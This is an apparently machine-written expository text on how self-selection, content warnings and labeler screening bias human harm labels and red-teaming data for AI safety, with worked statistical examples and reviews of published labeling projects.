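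COVID-19 vaccination surveys gave researchers a rare chance to check survey estimates against the truth, because governments counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues) compared three American surveys with the official count in 2021. A survey that recruited through Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week, and by May it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by random sampling from postal addresses, was off by about 4 points. In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people would have been.

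Surveys in India and Germany had the same problem. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that the Indian version of the Facebook survey was off by 37 points on average, so its 25,000 weekly responses were only as informative as about two from a random sample. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 34 surveys in Germany had a median error of 9.8 points, and that most of the significant errors were overestimates.

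Selection may not explain all of these errors. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that Meng's framework does not account for sources of survey error other than sampling bias. For instance, some people may have misreported whether they had a dose, and the calculation would have attributed that error to ρ. Harm labels could have the same problem, because the wording of the question also affects the answers. Still, collecting more answers would not remove either kind of systematic error.

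A project can't estimate ρ from its own labels either, because everyone who supplied a label took part and the data contain nobody to compare them with. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) faced this problem in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* when they tried to recover users' true satisfaction with a chatbot from simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The plain average of the clicks was off by 25 to 43 points. Statistical corrections that used only the clicks and vague assumptions were still off by 22 to 33 points. The error fell to between 4 and 13 points only when the researchers supplied a rough idea of how readily people click each button.

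They also cite a deployed system in which 34% of the feedback was positive, while the corrected estimate of satisfactory answers was 83%. This gap would arise if dissatisfied users were nine or ten times as likely to give feedback as satisfied ones.

For vaccines, the official count supplied the missing information. Nobody keeps an official count of how many people find a joke hateful, so a harm-labeling project would have to collect its own benchmark. A true random sample of only 1,000 people would usually come within about 3 percentage points of the population's rate, but it is hard to get that many randomly chosen people to answer.

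### Low take-up and large bias are different things

The bias formula depends more on the pattern of participation than on its level, so the labels aren't necessarily suspect just because only 2% of the people who see an advertisement for harm labeling accept the job. If everyone in the example were a tenth as likely to opt in, the two groups would take part at rates of 0.02 and 0.05. The covariance and the average propensity would both fall by the same factor, so the pool's rate would stay at 46.3%.

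High take-up does not rule out bias. If all of the less sensitive people took part and 70% of the sensitive ones did, overall take-up would be 88%, but the pool's rate would be 49.5% and even a very large panel would get the label wrong. A project in which only 2% of each group took part would have no bias from who takes part.

High participation limits how large the bias can be. If 90% of people take part and the population rate is 52%, the pool's rate must be between about 47% and 58%, whoever the missing 10% are. If 38% take part, the pool's rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

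Survey researchers have found mixed evidence of a link between response rates and bias. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, analyzed 59 studies designed to measure the bias from people who don't respond. According to Jabkowski and colleagues' summary of that work, the response rate was a poor guide to the overall amount of bias. Cornesse and Bosnjak (2018) later analyzed 69 papers and did find more bias where response rates were lower.

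Jabkowski and colleagues examined 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020. Response rates fell over the period, but bias, which they measured by respondents' sex, did not rise. A survey can have the right number of women and still miss most of the people who avoid upsetting questions. All of these surveys also began with a random sample, which labeling projects almost never do. The result is a good reason not to condemn a labeling project for low take-up alone, but it gives little reason to trust the project.

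### When selection does no harm

Self-selection does not bias the labels if everyone is equally likely to take part, or if everyone would give the same label. It also causes no bias when both vary, as long as people's likelihood of taking part is unrelated to the label they would give.

Most people give the same label on factual tasks, but labels can differ even on simple perception tasks. Eckman and colleagues cite a study by Parrish and colleagues (2024) in which labelers in the United States were more likely than those in India to see a bird in an ambiguous image.

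Each text has its own covariance, so the same pool of labelers can produce ratings with little bias for threats and a large bias for jokes about religion. Participation can also differ between texts. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025), which applies survey researchers' categories of error to human feedback, notes that people who are willing to take part may still refuse certain sensitive questions. If a labeling form lets people skip texts, those who judge the most upsetting texts may differ from those who judge the rest.

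A biased rate doesn't always change the final label. If 95% of the sensitive group and 85% of the less sensitive group would call a blunt threat harmful, then with the same opt-in rates as before, the share who call it harmful falls from 89% in the population to 87% in the pool, which is still a majority.

Asking labelers to compare two replies may also offer some protection, because labelers who are lenient about everything can still agree with stricter ones about which reply is worse. If labelers differed only in leniency, losing the strict ones would have little effect on the comparisons. But groups sometimes rank things differently. In the study by Sap and colleagues, conservatives were more offended than liberals by swearing and less offended by anti-Black posts, so losing either group would change how the pool chose between a reply with swearing and a reply with anti-Black content.

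The vaccine surveys give some idea of how well differences can be estimated when bias makes averages wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the Facebook surveys did better, relative to a random sample, at estimating changes over time than at estimating overall uptake. The American survey also did better on the gap between men and women. But Bradley and colleagues found that the American survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the increase as well as the level. Its ranking of the states by uptake matched the official one poorly in March but much better by May. Differences are more reliable than averages only when the bias is roughly the same on both sides of the comparison.

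### Harms that nobody in the pool knows about

The calculation so far applies to labeling text that already exists. In red teaming, labelers also write the text. If the people who know about a certain harm don't take part, there may be no examples of it to label, in which case the bias formula can't be applied. This happened with attacks asking for harmful code, which were absent from Anthropic's 2022 collection.

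Suppose a scam targets one immigrant community in its own language, and 2% of the population knows of it, but only 0.5% of the people who write attacks for the project do. If the project recruits 50 writers independently, each has a 99.5% chance of not knowing of the scam, so the chance that none of them knows is 0.995^50, or 78%. If the project had recruited in proportion to the population, the chance would have been 0.98^50, or 36%.

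Both figures are optimistic, because a writer who knows about the scam may never think to write about it. If only one in five such writers did, the chance of missing it would rise to 95% with the skewed pool and 82% with the proportional one. Writers who come through the same vendor or recruit their friends are also likely to know the same things, so 50 of them are more likely to miss the scam than 50 independent writers.

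Adding more writers does help here, unlike with a biased rate, because a single good example puts the harm into the data, but hiring enough of them is expensive. It takes 149 writers under proportional recruitment, and 598 with the skewed pool, to bring the chance that none of them knows of the scam below 5%. Adding writers doesn't help if nobody from the community ever joins.

Reserving two of the 50 places for people from the community who know of the scam would do far better than a representative pool, which misses the scam more than a third of the time. Weighting can't supply examples that nobody wrote, so a project may want a deliberately unrepresentative group to write attacks, with many fraud investigators, programmers and members of small communities. The same group could be a poor choice for judging how harmful an average user would find the results.

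### Does training data need to represent anyone?

Meng's result and the vaccine surveys concern averages over a population. A developer could object that such averages are irrelevant because developers collect harm labels to teach a model to predict labels for new texts, not to find out what percentage of Americans dislike a post. A model might learn to predict those labels well from an unrepresentative group.

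In their 2024 paper, Eckman and colleagues agree that labels serve prediction and that it is less important for the labels on any single item to match the population's views. But they want those views represented across all the items, because much of the labeling still done by people consists of giving opinions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a model to the judgments of whoever gave them. If the people who take part are less likely to rate content as toxic, the model will also rate less content as toxic.

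The reply is right about the mechanism. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels learns to estimate what share of its labelers would say yes to a text like the one it is given. That share is an average over the labeler pool. In the joke example, a classifier with plenty of data would estimate about 0.46 when the population's figure is 0.52, and more labels from the same pool would only bring the estimate closer to 0.46. Meng's paper does not cover individual predictions, which it calls the harder problem and leaves to a sequel. But *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a machine-learning paper on the limits of passively collected data, reaches a similar conclusion about how poorly quantity makes up for quality.

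The error doesn't always change what the model does. A filter that blocks anything above 0.5 would wrongly let the joke through, but one that blocks anything above 0.3 would block it with either pool. The objection therefore has some merit for systems that only sort texts into two groups, as long as few texts score near the threshold.

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025), Eckman, Ma and colleagues tested this with a simulation. They reused the 3,000 labeled tweets from the experiment by Kern and colleagues and simulated a population that was half strict and half lenient. Strict people were 5 to 30 percentage points more likely to flag a tweet than the original labelers, depending on the run, and lenient people were less likely by the same amount. One training set had six strict and six lenient labels per tweet. Another had three strict and nine lenient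 labels per tweet. They then trained the same language model on each set.

For offensive language, the model's probabilities were further from the original labelers' rates when it learned from the lenient-heavy pool, and the error grew as the difference between the two groups increased. Its F1 score, which measures how well it sorts tweets into offensive and inoffensive, was about the same with either pool. A developer who checked only the F1 score would have seen no sign that the pool was skewed.

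The results for hate speech were erratic, probably because few of the tweets contained any. They became clearer when the researchers kept only tweets that between 40% and 60% of the original labelers had flagged. On those tweets, the unbalanced pools seemed to produce worse probabilities and worse sorting. This fits the arithmetic, since a shift of a few points changes the verdict only when labelers are almost evenly split. The simulation assumes a difference between strict and lenient people, so a developer can't use it to measure how skewed a real pool is. It does suggest that damage from a skewed pool will be easiest to find on contested texts, and that an average over the whole test set can hide it.

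## Warning labelers and letting them opt in or out

Most projects that collect harm labels let people avoid the material, either by skipping an item or by opting out of the whole job. This protects them, but the project loses their labels, which biases the data if they would have judged the material differently from those who accept it.

Qian and colleagues use a scenario built from documented cases to show what can happen without a warning. A crowdworker clicks on a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages sent to a suicide hotline. The worker finishes the task, can't sleep for days, and writes to the person who posted it that a warning would have kept them away. A warning would have spared this worker harm, but the project would have lost a labeler who knew how badly such messages can affect someone.

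### Forms of choice

Projects offer a choice at different moments, and the timing affects what they can learn about the people who say no.

| Form | When the labeler chooses | What the project can learn about refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Content warning in the task description | Before accepting | Usually nothing, because people just move on |
| Platform filter | Before the task appears in their list | Only what the platform shares |
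| Consent form for explicit material | Before the first item | How many people refuse, and which material they refuse if the form asks about each kind |
| Preview with a skip button | At each item | Who skipped what, if the software records it |
| Right to move to other work | At any time | Who moved, when, and how they had labeled until then |

Warnings vary a lot in how much detail they include. One designer interviewed by Qian and colleagues put keywords such as "toxicity" and "minority groups" in the task listing. Another warned workers that they might feel fear and depression. A third thought that an honest description of the task made a warning unnecessary.

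For Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming project, Ganguli and colleagues took advice from people who had worked on the safety of content reviewers at large technology companies. The instructions described the kinds of content to expect and why Anthropic was collecting it. Anthropic also recommended that red teamers take breaks and consider alternating with other, less harmful tasks.

Reviewers rating other people's attacks could skip a conversation after seeing a preview, but the documentation of the released data lists no field for skips. An entry with its three ratings would look the same whether none of the reviewers or half of them had skipped the conversation.

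These reviewers seemed happy with the work. Their average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and one called the tasks "so fun". But that average comes from 49 responses by 15 people to an optional survey, and all 15 had taken the job after a clear warning. The results exclude anyone who read the warning and declined.

For DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), 49 contractors judged whether text from language models was toxic. Google hired these contractors for many kinds of labeling and paid them by the hour. They could divide their time between toxic text and other tasks or opt out of the toxic text altogether, and some did opt out. The paper does not report how many did so or compare their labels with anyone else's.

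In a survey during the job, counting each person's most negative answer, 30.2% of the labelers said the task was much more harmful to their well-being than similar work without toxic language, and another 32.1% said it was a bit more harmful. The survey first appeared after 100 annotations, so people who left before that never answered it. The percentages fit 53 people, four more than the 49 in the labeler pool, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

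The two surveys asked different questions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, contractors hired for general labeling may well find toxic text harder to tolerate than freelancers who chose a job reviewing it.

Some recent projects ask for consent once, at the start. *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a study of hostility and support in online media, recruited four part-time labelers with help from a staffing agency and required them to sign a consent form before starting. The job paid $15 an hour for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks, so anyone who refused to sign would have given up roughly $2,400. A single refusal would also have changed a quarter of the labeler pool.

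xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, reportedly asked for much broader consent. According to The Independent, citing a Washington Post investigation, the company allegedly had some employees sign a waiver. In it they agreed to handle disturbing material, including violence and sexual content, and acknowledged that this might traumatize them.

In Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* (2025), twelve current and former xAI workers said they regularly came across sexually explicit content. Some of it was AI-generated material showing the sexual abuse of children, according to Futurism's *Grok's Populi*. Business Insider interviewed more than 30 people, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). People who agree to talk to a journalist are a self-selected group, so these numbers don't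 show how common the experience was among all the workers.

A single waiver that covers all content also makes selection cruder, because someone who could label sexual jokes but not scenes of violence has to accept both or decline both.

### Why designers hesitate to warn people

Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design harm-labeling tasks, 16 in industry and seven at universities. Many saw a trade-off between disclosure and data quality, worrying that warnings would damage the data.

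Two designers said that extensive screening or disclosure could shrink the pool of workers and delay the project. Others worried that a warning about bias or toxicity might prime workers to look for it. To avoid this, one designer preferred to tell workers that the task was about their opinions of a computer system.

A warning can affect labels through selection, by changing who takes part, and through priming, by changing how those people answer. A project could measure priming by giving a random half of its labelers a more detailed warning after everyone has agreed to the work. If few people then leave, any difference between the two halves' labels would be mostly due to priming. The comparison would provide no information about people who had declined earlier.

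A few designers worried about selection. One did not use Prolific's filter for workers who had opted in to sensitive tasks, because the project needed people who were "sensitive to a particular extent". Another avoided screening questions so as not to exclude marginalized people. Both decisions could make a pool more representative, but skipping the filter also means offering the task to people who have not said in advance that they are willing to see such material.

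Other designers thought warnings improved the data. They believed honest descriptions earned them a good reputation among workers and attracted attentive people. One noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly, possibly because upset workers had stopped paying attention.

If that is right, some people who aren't warned will quit when they see the material, and others will stay but rush through it. The project still loses the judgment of people who find the content upsetting, and the loss is harder to notice because some of them keep supplying labels.

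Qian and colleagues call the choice between disclosure and data quality a false binary, and point out that little research shows that disclosure does any damage. But with so little research, the designers could still be right. The interviews recorded what designers believed and remembered, and contain no data on who declines after a warning.

### What workers and platforms want

*Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025), a later study, included the other people affected by these decisions. It used individual sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three people who worked for labeling platforms. Participants described their own tasks, then criticized and redesigned mock-ups of warnings and filters.

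The sessions revealed a gap in responsibility. Workers assumed that someone had checked the tasks for harm, while designers assumed that people who couldn't handle the material would stay away. The two groups also meant different things by "sensitive". One designer took it to mean private information about workers, and another thought of the warnings before films on Netflix. A worker could therefore misunderstand what a task contained even if its warning was accurate.

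One designer predicted that most workers would turn on a filter that hid sensitive tasks, leaving too few people to do them. The workers were more divided. Three preferred to decide task by task, and there was some concern that filters would leave less work to choose from. Another worker wanted filters for particular categories, and a few said they would accept fewer tasks to protect their health.

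Workers may agree to a task without being comfortable with it. One worker said that many people ignore warnings because they just want the money. Another found part of a task stressful but felt they had to finish. Workers may also not know their limits beforehand. One learned that they never wanted to see people being injured only when a task showed them a violent fight.

Some workers had grown used to harmful material. If this also changes what they consider harmful, standards could drift on a project that keeps inviting back the same willing people, even though nobody has joined or left.

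Like the interviews, the co-design sessions did not measure who declines. Every participant had done this kind of task for at least a month, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who stayed. People who read one warning and never came back could have told the researchers the most about refusals, but they were the hardest to recruit.

### Who volunteers for sensitive topics

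Survey researchers have studied a similar decision for decades: whether people agree to answer questions about sex, violence or illness. Groves, Singer and Corning (2000), in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation*, proposed that each feature of a request, such as its topic or payment, makes a person more or less likely to accept. The strength of that effect is the feature's leverage, which differs from person to person. A feature also has more effect if the request makes it prominent, which the theory calls saliency.

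On this theory, a content warning makes the topic more salient. People who dread the topic become more likely to refuse, and people who care about it may be more likely to accept. An advertisement that leads with the hourly rate makes money salient instead and should attract people with a wider range of feelings about the topic.

In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004) tested whether people are more likely to take a survey when its topic interests them. They took names from lists of people likely to be interested in particular topics, such as teachers and new parents, and varied the topic of the survey they offered. People's odds of cooperating were about 40% higher when the topic was likely to interest them.

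An effect of that size would usually cause a modest bias. Suppose half of a population is interested in a topic and few people in either half take part. The interested half would then supply about 58% of the pool. If interested people were 30 percentage points more likely to call a text harmful, the share of the pool calling it harmful would be about 2.5 points higher than in the population. Harmful content could affect participation much more than an ordinary survey topic does, but we can't tell from the experiment how much more.

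Strassberg and Lowe (1995), in *Volunteer Bias in Sexuality Research*, found that people who volunteered for a sexuality study had more positive attitudes to sex, less guilt about it and more sexual experience than people who declined. Labelers who opt in to sexual content might differ in the same ways, and so be slower to call it harmful.

Studies of trauma suggest that the people most affected may decline to take part. In *Importance of high response rates in traumatic stress research*, Weisæth (1989) studied employees who had been through an industrial disaster. Those who at first resisted taking part tended to be in worse psychological condition. If the researchers had accepted these refusals, they would have underestimated the psychological harm.

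It is less clear that warnings themselves drive people away. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2024) combined the experiments on this question. Warnings made people more anxious beforehand but did not reliably make them avoid the material, and in some circumstances more people chose to look at it. This is evidence against the designers' fear that a warning will leave too few labelers. But the result may not apply to labelers, because they are choosing whether to do weeks of paid work with upsetting material, not whether to look at one item in an experiment.

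The most direct test of whether opting in changes harm labels would compare the labels of people who accept this work with the labels that people who decline it would have given. Neither study by Qian and colleagues made this comparison, and neither did DeepMind or Anthropic. The claim that opting in changes labels is therefore an inference from evidence that people's attitudes affect their labels and separate evidence that attitudes affect who volunteers for sensitive research.

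### Distress and commitment

The same topic may deter labelers who find it painful and attract others who want to do something about it.

Nine undergraduate volunteers labeled *AUTALIC* (2024), a dataset of language that demeans autistic people. They first attended an orientation session with detailed warnings, and they could withdraw at any time. Some had volunteered because they cared deeply about the subject, and at least three identified as neurodivergent. Self-selection may have made the pool more like the people such language targets and less like the general public, so whether it improved the labels depends on whose judgment they are meant to reflect.

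Labelers can also volunteer out of commitment to something other than the harm they are labeling. OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open-source chatbot, and more than 13,000 people wrote or rated its conversations. The project was open to almost anyone but drew a narrow group. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that 89.1% of the annotators identified as male and that their median age was 26. They probably joined out of enthusiasm for open-source AI, but they also rated whether messages contained hate speech or sexual content.

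The two kinds of selection can cancel out for one text but not for another. In this invented example, one text is a demeaning joke about disabled people and the other is a graphic description of an injury.

| | Easily distressed | Committed | Everyone else | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 20% | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Chance of opting in | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Share of the pool | 7% | 21% | 72% | 100% |
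| Would call the joke harmful | 80% | 80% | 40% | 52% |
| Would call the description harmful | 80% | 40% | 40% | 48% |

In the pool, 51% would call the joke harmful, almost the same as in the population, because committed labelers have replaced distressed ones and the two groups agree on this text. Only 43% of the pool would call the description of the injury harmful, five points below the population, because the committed labelers don't share the distressed group's reaction to gore. A project that checked its pool only against texts like the joke would wrongly conclude that opting in had not skewed its labels.

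Platforms can deliberately strengthen this selection. In the co-design study by Qian and colleagues, a platform's product manager described limiting tasks about self-harm to experts, and cited counterterrorism workers as an example of a well-prepared audience. Such people may well cope better with disturbing content, but they may also judge it by professional standards, in which case the labels would no longer represent ordinary users.

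### Keeping consent while losing less information

People have a right to refuse disturbing work, and a more representative dataset doesn't justify exposing them to it without warning. But if the people most hurt by certain content have no influence on the labels, a filter trained on those labels may let that content through to others like them. Some designs ease this conflict, though none removes it.

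When labelers can opt out, the easiest safeguard is to record skips. Suppose that 100 labelers see a preview of a text, 20 skip it, and 36 of the remaining 80 call it harmful. A dataset without skips would show a rate of 45%. With skips recorded, the rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the skippers would have called the text harmful, to 56%, if all of them would have, so the majority verdict is uncertain. If only two people had skipped the text and 44 of the other 98 had called it harmful, the range would be 44% to 46%, and the skips could not have changed the verdict.

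A skip shouldn't count as a vote for "harmful", because people also skip texts that are long, boring or confusing. The skip button could offer optional reasons, including "I can already tell that this is harmful". People who chose that reason would supply a label without having to read the rest of the text.

Consent forms can ask about each category of content separately. One worker in the co-design sessions was resigned to seeing explicit content in general but wanted the platform to enforce their refusal to see racist content, which had hurt them personally. With separate consent, that worker could still label sexual content or threats. Each category would then have a different pool of labelers, and the project would need to report the size of each pool. Somebody also has to sort the texts by category beforehand. An employee of one platform said this was the main obstacle, because reliable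 sorting requires a large set of accurately labeled tasks.

More precise warnings may also keep labelers who would otherwise refuse only because they imagined something worse. Another platform representative suggested telling labelers the odds, for example that one item in 100 will contain a certain kind of harm. That seems more useful than the word "sensitive", provided the project has sampled enough of its material to know the figure.

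Projects can also make the exposure milder. Welbl and colleagues made sure that at most 30% of the texts for labeling had an automatic toxicity score above 0.5. They still included more high-scoring texts than random sampling would have, so they weighted the ratings to estimate how toxic each model's output was overall. Blurring images or removing their color can reduce the shock, but it could also change the label if the lost detail is what makes an image harmful.

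Pay is harder to get right. Workers in the co-design study thought disturbing tasks deserved more money, and several suggested $30 to $50 an hour. One designer objected that higher pay would lead sensitive people to accept work they should avoid. Including them could make the pool more representative, because sensitive people are the ones it tends to lose. But the designer's ethical objection is still serious, since higher pay makes the work harder to refuse for someone who needs the money.

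Paying people who quit partway for the work they have done avoids some of this pressure. Several workers asked for partial payment, and one designer was willing to pay it and use the unfinished work. Partial payment might also encourage cautious people to try a task, because they would lose less by leaving. Some current tasks don't offer it. A designer in the earlier interviews told workers that they could quit at any time, but those who did lost their pay.

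It also helps to ask people why they are leaving. Qian and colleagues report that one platform showed its feedback form only at the end of a task, so people who left early never saw it. Another designer adapted a survey tool to show a feedback form when someone tried to exit. For people who decline at the start, a single optional question could separate those who dislike the subject from those who dislike the pay. The project would then know whether it was losing people because of the content, though it would still be missing their labels.

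## Screening labelers by skill, agreement and demographics

People who accept harm-labeling work must still pass the project's filters. These exclude people who would label badly, but most filters also exclude some careful people who would reach different conclusions.

| Filter, in the usual order | Error it prevents | Whose judgment it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Country and language | Missing slang, local laws and references | Users abroad, immigrants, people who speak only a local language |
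| Platform reputation | Rushed or fraudulent work | Newcomers, and people whose answers task posters have rejected |
| Education or expertise | Overlooking technical dangers | Ordinary users |
| Entry test of skill | Misreading texts or guidelines | Capable people who write plainly or in a second language |
| Agreement with researchers | Ignoring the project's definition of harm | People who understand the definition but draw the line elsewhere |
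| Attention checks | Random or automated answers | People who are tired, distracted or upset |
| Later removal of outliers | Declining effort, cheating | Minorities who disagree consistently |

### Country, reputation and education

Anthropic and OpenAI recruited labelers from different parts of the world in 2022, although both mainly wanted judgments about English text. Bai and colleagues, who used US workers for Anthropic, also tried MTurk's general and international workforce. They thought the quality of its work was considerably lower, but they based this on spot-checks, not a systematic comparison.

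OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports a demographic survey that 19 of them answered. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. None of the respondents was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors did not represent the people who would use the models or be affected by them.

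Language requirements can exclude people even when a project sets out to capture local views. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models handle laws and taboos in India, South Korea, Singapore and three other parts of Asia. Its raters had to be fully bilingual in English and the local language and have relevant work experience. Tamil speakers who knew no English could not take part, and they may well be older or hold more traditional views than bilingual professionals.

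Reputation filters depend on the opinions of earlier task posters. Amazon gives its "master" qualification to workers with a strong record across many tasks. If many workers set their own opinions aside to get paid, as some told Hettiachchi and colleagues, filtering by reputation favors people who are good at guessing what a poster wants. That skill is useful for transcribing receipts but less useful for finding out what people consider harmful.

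Some vendors also screen for temperament. DesiCrew, which supplied some of the labelers for Pluralis, interviews candidates to assess their resilience before they work with disturbing material. This is a sensible way to protect people, but the candidates who fail the screening may be the ones who would have judged the material most severely.

Education matters more when a task is technically hard. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a model that answers questions using web searches, describes contractors who usually had at least an undergraduate degree and first completed a paid trial of a few hours. Comparing two answers took them about ten minutes. Labelers judging harm may need similar skill to spot a dangerous drug dose, but not to tell whether a joke is cruel.

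### Tests of skill and tests of agreement

Meta gave applicants four tests before they could work on Llama 2, its chat model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the first test allowed 50 minutes for grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing answers. In the third, applicants graded and ranked answers in 31 questions that members of Meta's team had also completed, and passed only if they agreed with the team on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote responses to at least six of 18 prompts, which Meta's staff read.

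The 31 questions measured agreement on the quality of answers in general, so an applicant could write well, read the guidelines carefully and still fail. The 42-question test also checked whether applicants followed Meta's guidelines on sensitive topics.

OpenAI tested whether applicants agreed with its researchers about which prompts and responses were sensitive, meaning that they could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political. Applicants also ranked responses by quality and wrote replies to prompts that needed tact. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own sensitivity marks and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the replies. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

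This test may have offset some of the self-selection at earlier stages. Opt-in rules may lose people who find harmful content upsetting, whereas OpenAI wanted people who noticed it. But applicants got credit only for noticing what OpenAI's researchers had noticed, so someone who recognized an insult the researchers had missed would have lost marks.

Anthropic judged workers by their writing and decided against filtering on agreement, although it banned a few people whose work was very poor. When its researchers later labeled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Bai and colleagues call this poor, although they suspect that the sample was unrepresentative of their data. The comparisons came from a test set that covered both helpfulness and harm, so the figure does not isolate disagreement about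 harm. The disagreement could reflect careless workers, unusual standards among the researchers, or many pairs of replies that were about equally good.

*BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of harm labels and preferences, reports much stricter standards. Its 70 full-time crowdworkers had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. The researchers then checked batches of finished work and accepted only those with at least 90% agreement. Agreement started at 60–70% despite the entry test and rose to 88–92% over two months.

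Workers and researchers had disagreed most about how correct a reply must be to count as harmless and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control and marijuana legalization. Some of the improvement probably came from a better understanding of the definitions. On gun control, however, 70 people may simply have learned which answer the researchers would accept.

These accounts are several years old, and developers have become less open since. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their methods, found no further information about how OpenAI selected labelers for GPT-4 and its follow-up work.

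### What an agreement test selects for

Suppose a project gives applicants 20 texts to label. Twelve are clear, and everyone labels them as the researchers do. The other eight are contested, such as jokes about religion. Half the applicants broadly share the researchers' view and have an 80% chance of agreeing with them on each contested text. The other half see these texts differently and have a 30% chance of agreeing on each. Everyone reads carefully and answers honestly.

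| | No test | Pass mark 16 of 20 | Pass mark 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate among people who share the researchers' view | – | 99% | 80% |
| Pass rate among everyone else | – | 19% | 1% |
| Share of the pool with the researchers' view | 50% | 84% | 99% |
| The pool's agreement with the researchers on similar texts | 82% | 89% | 92% |

To reach 16, an applicant needs to match the researchers on only four of the eight contested texts. Nearly everyone who shares the researchers' view does this, but fewer than one in five of the others do. The test therefore raises agreement by removing most of the people who disagree with the researchers. A project that reported 89% or 92% agreement after the test would seem to have reliable labels, but in this example the people it accepted are no better at the work than the people it rejected.

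It works almost as well when the researchers' own view is unusual. If only one applicant in five shared that view, about 95% of those who passed the stricter test would still share it. The researchers would have to reject five applicants out of six, and might conclude that good labelers are hard to find.

When labelers have been screened for agreeing with the researchers, high agreement is weak evidence that their labels match a wider population's judgment. It is better evidence that they are applying the researchers' definition, which may be all the project needs. For example, a developer with a written policy on what its chatbot may say about weapons needs labelers who apply that policy, whether or not they agree with it. But it is a mistake to describe labels from people screened this way as human preferences.

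In practice, screening doesn't always raise agreement. OpenAI hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors, without testing them, to see whether they would also like the trained models. The untested labelers agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. But these figures are weak evidence about how the screening affected labels about harm, because they cover every kind of request, and labelers marked only about 7% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as sensitive.

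A better entry test would use only the clear texts. Someone who guessed would have about a 0.02% chance of getting all twelve right, while every careful reader in the example would pass, whatever they think of jokes about religion. But if the researchers pick the texts that seem clear to them, they may include some that are clear only to people like themselves. It is safer to pick texts that a broad group of people labeled the same way in a pilot.

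### Datasets labeled by students and authors

Researchers can most reliably get labelers who agree with them by doing the labeling themselves. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents 11,100 chatbot responses to attempted attacks, labeled through an "internal author-annotation workflow".

Other projects keep harmful material away from external labelers even after testing them. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish language models, describes external labelers who passed a qualification task that included correcting flawed text. They then worked only on neutral prompts, such as creative writing and administrative questions, and never saw potentially harmful or polarizing ones.

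Six university students labeled AIMS, a dataset of difficult prompts for training safety classifiers, as part of their coursework. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) reports that the four men and two women were about 20 to 25 years old, came from several continents, and had all taken courses in natural language processing.

After a shared trial of 30 prompts, each student received prompts from a different part of the difficulty range, as estimated by a group of classifiers. This spread the work evenly but tied each level of difficulty to one person's standards. Only 225 of the 1,275 prompts in the final dataset had labels from more than one student. If the student with the prompts closest to 50% was unusually strict, a classifier would learn that such prompts are harmful, and the data would contain few other students' labels to correct this.

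The students could flag a prompt for removal if it was nonsensical, too ambiguous, or something they did not wish to label. The project dropped 11.4% of the annotations, mostly because of these flags. Since the same flag covered every reason, nobody can tell which prompts were confusing and which were too unpleasant, or estimate how the refusals affected the labels.

The students labeled 27.5% of the prompts differently from the original dataset. They changed 15.2% of all prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. These changes nearly cancel out, so someone comparing only the overall share of harmful prompts would have seen little sign of how much the labels depended on who did the labeling. Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, so the rate of disagreement would probably be lower on ordinary ones.

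A small group of insiders can still produce useful labels. They know the definitions and can discuss hard cases, and using them avoids exposing strangers to disturbing text. When Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on the students' labels instead of the original ones, its average score on outside data rose slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811. But insiders don't always agree with one another. In Pluralis, nine of the paper's co-authors, eight of them graduate students, rated the responses to Korean-language prompts. Their agreement was about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement among a vendor's raters was above 0.9 on the English versions. The prompts differed in wording as well as language, so the comparison can't show which group was better.

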